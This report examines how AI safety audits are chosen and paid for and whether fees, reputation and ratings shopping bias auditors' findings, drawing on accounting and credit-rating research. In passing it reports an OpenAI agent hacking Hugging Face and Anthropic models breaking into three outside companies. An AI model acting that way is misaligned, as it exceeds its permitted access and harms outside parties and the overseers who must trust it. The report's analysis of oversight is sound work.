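# Whether AI companies pay more for favourable audits, and how fees affect what auditors find

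## How AI companies are audited, and who chooses and pays the auditor

An AI audit is an examination of an AI company's models or practices by an outside organisation, which reports its findings to the public, a regulator, an insurer or sometimes only the company's own board. The companies audited are mainly developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So far, these audits have mostly been voluntary. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, and companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 have pledged to work with outside auditors. The audited company usually chooses its auditor, and in some cases also pays it. This raises a suspicion, familiar from accounting, that auditors will find what their clients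 want and that those who do will prosper.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For the most advanced AI, the paper also requires deep access to non-public information, and it concludes that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. This report also uses the broader sense, because a company can put financial pressure on someone who tests one model for two weeks as easily as on someone who inspects the whole firm. An auditor here is any organisation outside the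 AI company that examines its models or practices and reports to others. Many of these organisations call themselves evaluators.

Most outside audits so far have examined the models themselves. Auditors give a model tasks to measure what it can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and increasingly what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how models could be misused in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how they affect people's beliefs, and whether they can carry out long sequences of actions on their own. Auditors separately test safeguards, such as the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests, by trying to get past them. Security audits cover theft and sabotage, especially theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it.

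Company practices have had the least attention. They include who may approve a release, how staff respond to an alarming test result, and whether monitoring software covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on such procedures as on the model. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo, an evaluator that wants deeper access for itself, points out that no test at that stage could have caught the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

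Stein and colleagues divide each of these audits into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A company can influence any of them. For example, it can shape the result by supplying the test questions or choosing which documents the auditor sees, without discussing the verdict.

AI auditors have unusual latitude when they judge the evidence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in *Scientific American*, reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)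 proposes building future audits around structured, standardised claims of this kind. A financial auditor can check a figure against a ledger, but an AI auditor often has to decide whether mixed evidence supports a rating of "low risk". Two honest auditors may well disagree, which leaves room for a client's preference to influence the conclusion.

A company's own staff test many of the same things as outside evaluators, usually earlier and with far better access. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. But staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early to meet a launch date. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, says outsiders add confirmation of the company's claims, methodological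 independence and extra expertise. A company can buy expertise from anybody, but confirmation and independence are of little use unless the outsider is free to disagree.

### Who the auditors are

The best-known auditors are small non-profit evaluators. METR reviews developers' risk assessments and measures what models can do unaided, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and that only a few hundred people in total work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Several of these groups belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association founded in December 2025 to set common standards.

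Consultancies have also become evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. A consultancy usually makes its money by selling advice and services to large companies, so the company it audits may also be its client for other work.

Accredited assurance firms such as Schellman come from the older trade of certifying computer security, where a separate body confirms that the certifier is competent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the firm's chief executive, asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells the accredited services that the article discusses, so the question also promotes its business.

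Governments run their own institutes. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Nine countries and the European Union have joined a network that works on shared methods. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

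### Choosing, paying and relying

Stein and colleagues sort outside auditors into those "selected or paid by the AI developer" and those independent of it. However, the party that selects the auditor may not be the one that pays. A company may choose an auditor whose costs a charity covers. The auditor then doesn't depend on the company for a fee, but the company can still decide not to invite it back. Or a regulator may assign an auditor and bill the company, so that the company funds the audit but has little hold over the auditor.

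At present, AI companies mostly choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an overstatement, because government institutes also test models, though they too have done pre-release testing by agreement with the developers. Companies that choose an auditor also tend to set its terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

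The people who rely on an audit report often neither choose nor pay the auditor. They include hospitals deciding whether to buy a system, insurers pricing policies, investors and legislators, and few of them could check the evidence themselves. The company also relies on the audit to find faults before they become expensive, and it needs accurate findings for that. It may prefer a more favourable version for customers and investors.

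Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and money from the developers. They also list alternatives, including pooled funding, in which companies contribute to a common fund that none of them controls. The table compares the options.

| Who pays | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, to certify consumer products | Long established; developers also supply part of AI evaluators' income |
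| Users of the report | An insurer pays for an audit before it covers an AI developer | Proposal for AI |
| Pooled funding | All developers pay a levy, and an independent body spends it on audits | Proposal for AI |
| Government | The UK funds AISI | In use |
| Philanthropy | Charitable foundations fund non-profit evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum | In use |

Interest in the unused rows is growing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV, inspection bodies that date back to steam boilers, as its model and urges creating trusted institutions before the first disaster. Philanthropy is not a neutral source of funding either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces many of the Forum's members to donors in effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and to people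 who have moved between evaluators, foundations and AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for those ties. A donor may want alarming findings, or may hold shares in an AI company and want reassuring ones.

### Kinds of payment

Under a fixed fee, the company owes a sum agreed in advance, whatever the auditor finds. Under a contingent fee, how much the company pays, if anything, depends on the result. An example is a bonus for clearing a model in time for its launch. Opposition to contingent fees is about the closest the field has to a consensus. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*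 sets the same rule for a university programme that assesses AI systems on clinical scenarios, where assessors also lock their scoring criteria before looking at any output.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the rule but think it isn't enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still believe that getting the next contract depends on this year's verdict. A series of fixed fees can then work much like a contingent fee.

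Fees for other services are what the auditor earns from the same company for consulting, software or training. The Forum's letter would bar embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's) from any other significant business with that company. Even small sums can matter if they make up a large share of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions start to worry about independence when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, and there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay under such a limit.

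Payment in kind includes computing credits, which let the auditor use a company's models or machines for free. Testing a model requires running it, so free use of the model during an audit may just be an expense of the job, but credits that the auditor can spend on its own unrelated research are income.

### Conflicts of interest, biased findings and bribes

An auditor is independent if it does not depend on the audited company financially, personally or practically in any way that could affect its findings. Owning shares in the company or taking fees from it creates financial dependence. Krywko illustrates personal dependence by quoting Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge and go to the Friday drinks, until "the staffers become almost your friends". Practical dependence comes from access,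 because evaluators cannot evaluate the next model unless the company gives them access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began to embed evaluators in autumn 2026, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports doubts about how much OpenAI's embedded evaluators will be able to see.

An auditor has a conflict of interest when it, or someone working for it, stands to gain or lose by what the audit concludes, even if no one does anything wrong. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The Forum's standard for evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025, has a checklist that includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company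 or its direct competitors. The form was truthfully answered "No", because the question does not cover job talks. It does not cover past consulting for the audited company either.

A bribe is a payment or favour given in exchange for a particular finding, and nothing in that example suggests one. The example also doesn't establish a biased finding, meaning a conclusion that leans further one way than the evidence warrants. Bak-Coleman goes on to describe such evaluations as captured, but the examples don't support that stronger claim. Showing bias would require comparing the finding with the underlying evidence, or with the conclusion an auditor without the conflict drew from it. Bias can also arise without corrupt intent. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may unconsciously favour the client, in which case they would sincerely deny being biased.

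### Two questions about money

The suspicion that companies pay for favourable audits combines two claims. The first is that the same auditor would report more favourable findings about a company if that company paid for the audit than if someone else did. The second is that auditors earn more when their findings are favourable.

An auditor's findings can depend on who pays even if lenient audits earn no higher fee, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, audit AI models, and four in every ten models deserve to fail. In the first case, both firms fail all four when a public fund pays them, but only two when the developers pay. Every audit earns $1 million, and the firms get equal amounts of work. The payer affects the findings, but neither firm earns more by being lenient. In the second case, Alder always fails four models and Birch always fails two, whoever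 pays, because Birch uses an easier test. Developers pay Alder $1 million an audit and Birch $1.5 million. Birch earns an extra $500,000 per audit for being lenient, although neither firm's findings depend on who pays.

The second version also makes the first question harder to study. Developers who are free to choose will tend to pick Birch. If the public fund prefers Alder, the audits that companies pay for will look more lenient as a group than those the fund pays for, because companies chose an auditor who was already more lenient. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that company money had changed the auditors' judgment. To isolate the effect of payment, a study has to follow the same auditors under different payers, or assign auditors to companies at random.

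The fee per audit can also mislead. If Birch charged the same $1 million as Alder but won twice as many contracts by being lenient, leniency would still make it more money, but comparing fees per audit would not show this.

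## The argument that companies reward lenient auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that AI companies which choose and pay their own auditors will favour lenient ones. Weil, a law professor, objects to a popular plan for regulating AI in which governments would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify that developers meet safety outcomes set by the state. Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. A prominent version of the plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would license several IVOs in each field so that they compete for developers' business. Supporters expect this competition to keep standards expert and up to date, but Weil expects it to lower them. An IVO that needs repeat business from developers has a reason to grade leniently,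 and a developer that shops around will find a lenient IVO.

Weil's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that if one agency refused a top rating, the bank went to another.

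Raji, Xu and colleagues reached a similar view of AI audits in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), four years before Weil. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and concluded that companies should ideally neither select their auditors nor pay them directly. They warned that if the company also decides what the auditor may examine, an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

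The argument assumes that companies gain from a pass, know which auditors are lenient and can switch to them. It also assumes that auditors want repeat business and that the people who rely on the report can't tell when an auditor has been lenient. If they could, they would give a lenient pass little weight. Some of these assumptions fit AI much better than others.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

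A favourable audit is already useful for marketing. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised its product as "100% accurate" by a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's faces. New laws are making a favourable audit more valuable. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot in which certification can help a company defend itself in civil cases, and an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, creates an official designation for IVOs but does not require developers to use them.

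Weil worries most about laws that would protect certified developers from being sued, as an earlier version of SB 813 would have done. Such a law would remove a developer's reason to reduce any risk that could lead to a costly lawsuit, leaving it with a reason to do only what earns the certificate. A certificate from a lenient IVO would also give as much protection in court as one from a strict IVO, even if nobody trusted the lenient one.

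However, many AI audits do not end in a pass or a fail. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators seldom verify a company's specific claims. An evaluator who measures how much a model helps novices with biology can still soften the report's wording, but does not issue a certificate that the company could pay for. Weil's argument therefore applies more directly to the certification that legislators are planning than to most evaluations so far.

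Companies are well placed to recognise a lenient auditor because their own staff have usually tested the model first and notice when an outsider misses a fault they already know about. They may not need to look for leniency if they can write the terms of the audit. Raji and colleagues describe two such audits of AI hiring software. The vendor Pymetrics helped frame the questions that its auditors would ask. Another vendor, HireVue, controlled the scope of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, handled all publicity about the results and required anyone reading the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both cases show companies controlling an audit, but neither shows a company paying more for a lenient auditor. Companies also know much less about how an auditor has treated their rivals than about their own audits, because most evaluation contracts are confidential.

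AI developers would find it harder to switch auditors, because one that disliked SecureBio's conclusions about biological risks, or Apollo Research's about deception, would have few equally credible alternatives. But as long as audits are voluntary, a developer can also choose not to have one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which verifiers compete with each other and the scheme competes with the existing legal system. Even an auditor with no rivals may therefore feel pressure to please developers. Mandatory audits would remove the option of going without, but they would probably also attract new auditors, which would make switching easier.

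The argument's most doubtful assumption for AI today is that auditors want repeat business. Donors support many evaluators, and some evaluators refuse company money. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit auditor, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Evaluators also cannot take every job, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators choose partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from it. Threatening to withhold a contract therefore puts little pressure on such evaluators, although they may still want access to the company's next model. The threat is more serious for a consultancy or a new commercial auditor that depends on fees.

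People who rely on an audit often see only a certificate or a short public report, from which they can learn little about how hard the auditor looked. Weil adds that customers may not demand strictness even if they could recognise it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt. An AI model that gets out of control might instead attack a company that is neither its developer nor its customer, and buyers of AI have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. This difference matters less for everyday faults, because a hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic system will have to deal with the misdiagnosed patients.

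Supporters of IVOs reply that the government could revoke the licence of any that are too lenient. Weil answers that this would take officials who can check the auditors' technical judgments, and that a government with such officials would have much less reason to outsource the work. That goes too far, because rechecking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. But officials would still need to understand the evidence well enough to tell a lenient verdict from a reasonable one. Weil accepts that auditors also care about their reputations, but expects the prospect of repeat business to influence them more.

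### A worked example

Suppose that 70 per cent of AI models are safe and that every auditor passes all the safe ones. A strict auditor also passes 10 per cent of the unsafe models, and a lenient auditor passes 80 per cent. Out of 100 models, the strict auditor passes 73 (70 safe and 3 unsafe) and the lenient auditor passes 94 (70 safe and 24 unsafe).

Suppose any pass is worth $100 million to a company, whichever auditor grants it, and the company does not know whether its model is safe. Choosing the lenient auditor raises its chance of a pass by 21 percentage points, so it would pay up to $21 million more for a lenient audit than for a strict one. A company that knew its model was unsafe would pay up to $70 million more, because its chance of a pass would rise from 10 to 80 per cent. One that knew its model was safe would pay nothing extra, so the demand for leniency comes disproportionately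 from companies whose models most need a strict audit.

An auditor can't necessarily charge as much as the company would be willing to pay. Say a strict audit costs the auditor $10 million, since it takes many experts and a lot of testing, and a lenient one costs $1 million. If strict auditors charged $10 million and there were only one lenient auditor, the lenient one could charge up to $31 million. But if many lenient auditors compete, they will undercut each other until the fee is close to $1 million.

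| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 10% | 80% |
| All models that pass | 73% | 94% |
| Unsafe models as a share of those that pass | 4% | 26% |
| Cost of an audit | $10 million | $1 million |
| Fee when many lenient auditors compete | At least $10 million | About $1 million |
| Average gain to the company, after the fee | At most $63 million | About $93 million |

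The company is $30 million better off with the lenient auditor, and $9 million of that comes from the lower fee. The strict auditor would lose money on every audit if it matched that price, so it loses its clients and goes out of business. In this example, companies reward leniency with more clients rather than higher fees, and each lenient auditor stays in business while earning only about enough to cover its costs. Researchers who looked for higher fees would find that lenient auditors charge less.

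This result depends heavily on the assumption that a pass is worth $100 million whichever auditor gives it. A model has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe before any audit. A pass from the lenient auditor lowers that only to 26 per cent, whereas a pass from the strict one lowers it to 4 per cent. Customers who knew this would value the strict pass far more, and the case for reputation as a safeguard starts from this possibility. If a strict pass were still worth $100 million, the company would prefer the strict auditor once a lenient pass was worth less than about $68 million.

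The example also assumes that nothing stops lenient auditors from entering the market. Other industries usually have some barrier. Raji and colleagues found an accreditation scheme in every third-party system they surveyed where the audited party picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues say nobody has yet built the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators.

### Ways to reward an auditor

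An extra fee is the most obvious reward for a favourable finding, but competition can remove it, as in the example. Renewal of the contract may matter more. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "low-balling", in which an accounting firm discounts its first audit to win a client it expects to profit from later. A firm that loses $2 million on the first audit and expects to make $1 million on each of the next five has a strong reason to keep the client happy, even though its first fee is unusually low. Studies disagree on whether low-balling makes auditors more compliant.

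AI audit contracts could come up for renewal often. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. An auditor could therefore depend on one company for several contracts a year. A reputation for being easy to work with could also bring it business from other developers, though there are not many frontier developers.

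Consulting work can be worth more than the audit. By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, the major accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing. Such a firm could charge a normal fee for a lenient audit and collect its reward through a separate consulting contract. Raji and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to the accounting practices that overstated Enron's profits. Researchers still dispute how often consulting fees bias audits.

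Some rewards go to individual auditors. A large audit firm may not need any particular client, but the partner in charge of a client's audit may need to keep that client to get promoted. An auditor may also hope for a job at the company. Neither kind of reward would appear in a comparison of what companies pay audit firms.

### Choosing among honest audits

A company can get a misleadingly good report without corrupting anyone. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled a market in which a seller obtains several credit ratings and publishes only the best. Each agency gives its honest estimate, but the estimates differ by chance, and the seller picks one that errs in its favour.

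Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100, and honest auditors' scores vary around 60 with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. Suppose also that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A company that commissions one audit and always publishes it will get the right score on average, but if it commissions three and publishes only the highest, the published score will average about 68.5. The highest of three scores is too high by an average of 3/(2√π) standard deviations, or about 0.85, compared with about 0.56 for the highest of two and 1.16 for the highest of five.

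The same thing happens when the audit result is a pass or a fail. In the worked example, a strict auditor passes an unsafe model 10 per cent of the time. If a company hired three equally strict auditors whose mistakes were unrelated, its chance of getting at least one pass would be 27 per cent. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because competent auditors often find the same faults.

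Disagreement between auditors makes shopping around worthwhile. In a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp explain that rating agencies rate simple assets almost identically. Sellers of those assets publish every rating, since more information reassures buyers and raises the price. When an asset is complex enough for honest ratings to differ widely, the seller profits more by publishing only the best one. The seller may then prefer to make its next asset more complex, to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

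AI safety resembles the complex assets because it lacks agreed standards. By the same reasoning, a developer could benefit from keeping its safety claims vague, since auditors would disagree more about whether it had met them. But full audits are expensive and evaluators are scarce, which limits how many opinions a developer can collect on the same question.

Companies can more easily publish only their best results when tests cost little. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study of a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by performance. According to the study, Meta privately tested at least 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and companies could publish only their best version's score. The leaderboard did not audit safety. Some versions may have been better than others, so the top score could partly reflect quality, but the highest of 27 noisy scores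 will usually overstate how well that version performs.

Shopping works only if readers don't correct for it. A reader who knew that a score was the best of three could subtract the expected 8.5 points, but confidential contracts can hide how many audits the company commissioned. Skreta and Veldkamp also stress that shopping and pressure on rating agencies can each inflate ratings without the other. Paying auditors from a public fund would therefore not solve the problem if companies could still commission several audits and choose which one to publish.

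### Bias without intent

Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is probably rare among auditors and that unconscious bias is much more common. People who would benefit from a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and look harder for flaws in evidence against it. They don't realise they are doing this, so an investigator who searches their emails for proof of corruption will find nothing.

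Two features of auditing make this worse. Auditors usually approve or reject the company's own figures rather than producing their own, and people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. An auditor may let a borderline practice pass one year, excuse a slightly worse one the next to stay consistent, and eventually approve a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier mistakes. AI evaluators could face both problems if they review a developer's own risk report and return for each new model.

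Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five accounting problems that had no clear solution under the rules. Half were told that the audited company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference between the two groups' own estimates of the correct figures was not statistically significant.

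The bias could be larger in real audits. The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had no real fee or client to lose. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse. But the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous problems, so the effect may be smaller where the rules are clear. The experiment also cannot show whether the auditors were responding to the thought of payment or to loyalty towards the client.

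In a further experiment, the researchers asked members of the public to act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. The agents first reported publicly on what the company was worth. They then gave a private estimate and could earn $3 for coming close to the valuation of a neutral panel of experts. Even with this bonus, their private estimates leaned towards the side they had represented, which suggests that they believed their own advocacy.

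The accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They had already acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The two sides disagreed mainly about what to do while the evidence was still weak.

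## The argument that reputation and prestige reward strict auditors

A favourable audit helps a company only if other people believe it. Defenders of company-paid audits use this point to reach the opposite conclusion to Weil's. They argue that if customers ignore a pass from an auditor they think is lenient, companies will pay more for a strict one, and a well-regarded auditor won't risk its reputation to please one client. Brundage and colleagues apply a version of this argument to AI when they write that auditors' reputations "rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments".

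### What customers learn from a pass

In the worked example, 70 per cent of models are safe, and unsafe models pass 10 per cent of strict audits and 80 per cent of lenient ones. Every pass is worth $100 million, whichever auditor gives it. Suppose instead that customers know how strict each auditor is, and buy only if they are at least 90 per cent sure that a model is safe.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the confidence that a pass should produce. Divide the share of models that are safe and pass by the share of all models that pass:

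- Strict auditor: 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 96 per cent
- Lenient auditor: 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 74 per cent

Customers will buy from a company if it passes a strict audit but not if it passes a lenient one. A lenient pass is therefore worth nothing, and companies wouldn't pay even $1 million for it. A strict audit gives an average company a 73 per cent chance of gaining $100 million, so the strict auditor can charge well above the audit's $10 million cost.

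A high fee would also deter some companies with unsafe models. A company that knew its model was unsafe would have only a 10 per cent chance of passing the strict audit, so it wouldn't pay $15 million to try. McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars* (2003) finds something similar in a mathematical model of financial auditing, where companies that privately expect good results hire reputable auditors and the rest hire disreputable ones.

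However, customers reward an auditor only for being strict enough to give them the confidence they want. If they want 90 per cent confidence, an auditor could pass up to 26 per cent of unsafe models and still provide it. If customers were content with 72 per cent, a pass from a lenient auditor would satisfy them as well as one from a strict auditor, and it would cost less.

Customers can rarely see how an auditor did the work, so they judge it by its name. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that an auditor's brand name affects how likely investors and lenders think a company's accounts are to contain serious errors. They cite a survey of 881 small, privately held American companies. Of the 132 that had bought an audit voluntarily, 57 per cent said their main reason was credibility with outsiders. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*,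 describes similar evidence that in 1926, before American law required audits, companies with more debt and more outside shareholders were more likely to pay for one. Companies will evidently buy credibility even when no law requires an audit, but neither study shows that outsiders could tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

### When strictness goes unrewarded

If customers couldn't tell the two auditors apart, and each audited half of the models, a pass from either would raise their confidence only to 84 per cent. Neither pass would then be worth anything, and the strict auditor would have spent an extra $9 million for no benefit.

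A long record of passes barely helps customers tell the strict auditor from the lenient one, because both pass every safe model. A visible mistake is much more informative, because the lenient auditor is eight times as likely as the strict one to pass an unsafe model. A customer who was 90 per cent sure that an auditor was strict should be only 53 per cent sure after learning of one such mistake.

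In many kinds of audit, customers seldom learn of an auditor's mistakes. In *Sustainability assurance*, Enriques (2025) argues that reputation will be a weaker restraint on firms that check companies' environmental and social claims than on financial auditors. AI safety claims may be just as hard for outsiders to check. A business can use a model for years without finding out whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

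Customers must also care about the risk that the auditor is checking, which Weil doubts they will when the harm would fall on strangers.

Finally, a pass must be worth more to the company when people believe it. Simunic and Stein point out that a company that values only the signed opinion, perhaps because the law requires one, will choose the cheapest auditor. The same applies to a certificate that protects a developer in court. Laws that require audits can therefore weaken the reward for a good reputation, unless they also control who may audit.

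### When it pays to stay honest

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both find a fault and report it. She argued that large auditors have more reason to report faults, because an auditor caught misreporting for one client can lose its future profits from all its other clients.

McLennan and Park calculated how large a bribe a reputable auditor would refuse. In general terms, leniency doesn't pay as long as

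G ≤ d × δR / (1 − δ)

Here G is the one-time gain from being lenient, d is the chance of exposure, and R is the yearly profit the auditor earns from its reputation. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit next year. The fraction δR/(1 − δ) is the present value of the auditor's future profits from reputation.

Suppose a strict auditor does one audit a year, charging $15 million for work that costs it $10 million, so R is $5 million. If δ is 0.9, its future profits are worth $45 million. If leniency has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, the auditor should refuse any gain from it of up to $4.5 million.

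That limit is low compared with the sums at stake. Once the auditor has found a model unsafe, a pass would be worth up to $100 million to the company, which could offer the auditor much more than $4.5 million, for example through a consulting contract. Even without an offer, the auditor would save $9 million by secretly doing a lenient audit while charging for a strict one.

An auditor with ten such clients would have $50 million a year to lose, which raises the limit to $45 million. It would then have no reason to cut corners on a single audit unless it were offered a large enough payment. DeAngelo made this argument about auditor size, but there are too few frontier developers for a specialist AI auditor to have many clients. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated DeAngelo's assumption that auditing a client gets cheaper as the auditor learns its business. The future profits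 come from those savings, and as with low-balling, the client can threaten to take them away.

Rare catastrophes make d very small. In McLennan and Park's model, a dishonest auditor risks exposure only when its client's business fails and investigators look back at the audit. Business failures are fairly common, but an unsafe AI model might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack before its developer replaces it. If only such an attack would expose the auditor, the limit would fall from $4.5 million to $45,000. The auditor would need to earn $500 million a year from its reputation to restore the limit.

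Smaller incidents could expose a lenient auditor sooner, if someone reports them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of recent hacking by AI models only because the companies disclosed it. Anthropic reviewed its records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in *Rating the raters* that a good reputation can make leniency more tempting. In their model of credit-rating agencies, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. An agency that depends mainly on rating complex products is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. A false pass is worth most when it comes from an auditor people trust.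 Arruñada makes the same point about companies in financial trouble, which would most like an auditor who depends on them but appears independent.

Mathis and colleagues support their model by showing that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years. Honest mistakes about the housing market could also have raised ratings. For AI, their result favours auditors with a large business elsewhere, such as testing medical devices, that a scandal would damage. Consulting for the same AI developers wouldn't help, because a developer could use that work to reward leniency.

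An auditor that cares strongly about its reputation may still be inaccurate. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* distinguishes concern for reputation from concern for reliable ratings. An auditor could protect its name by agreeing with prevailing opinion, since it would look no worse than everyone else if that opinion proved wrong. It could also fail every doubtful model, because the public is more likely to hear about a dangerous model that passed than a safe one that failed. Arruñada warns of "defensive audits", in which auditors who fear heavy legal penalties use only evidence that would stand up in court and leave out their professional judgment. AI audits depend heavily on judgment, so leaving it out would be a serious loss.

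### What a high or low fee shows

A prestige premium is the extra fee an auditor can charge because its name makes a favourable report more believable. In McLennan and Park's model, reputable auditors earn this premium only because it is hard for others to build a good reputation. If too many auditors have good reputations, they compete on price, the premium shrinks and each has less to lose. In the example, a fall in the fee from $15 million to $11 million would cut the gain the auditor should refuse from $4.5 million to $900,000.

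Prestige can also lower fees, because a famous client makes an auditor look better. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) treat winning or losing a major client as a sudden change in an accounting office's reputation. A young AI evaluator that has worked with OpenAI or Google DeepMind can mention that work to donors, recruits and other clients, so it may work for a low fee or for free.

A high fee alone therefore doesn't show leniency. A $15 million fee could include a $5 million prestige premium for a strict audit that costs $10 million, or a $14 million reward for a lenient audit that costs $1 million. In *Do clients get what they pay for*, Moon (2018) separates the unexplained part of accounting fees into a part due to the auditor and a part due to the particular job, and expects the first part to rise with the auditor's reputation. Doing this for AI audits would require knowing what each auditor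 charges several clients.

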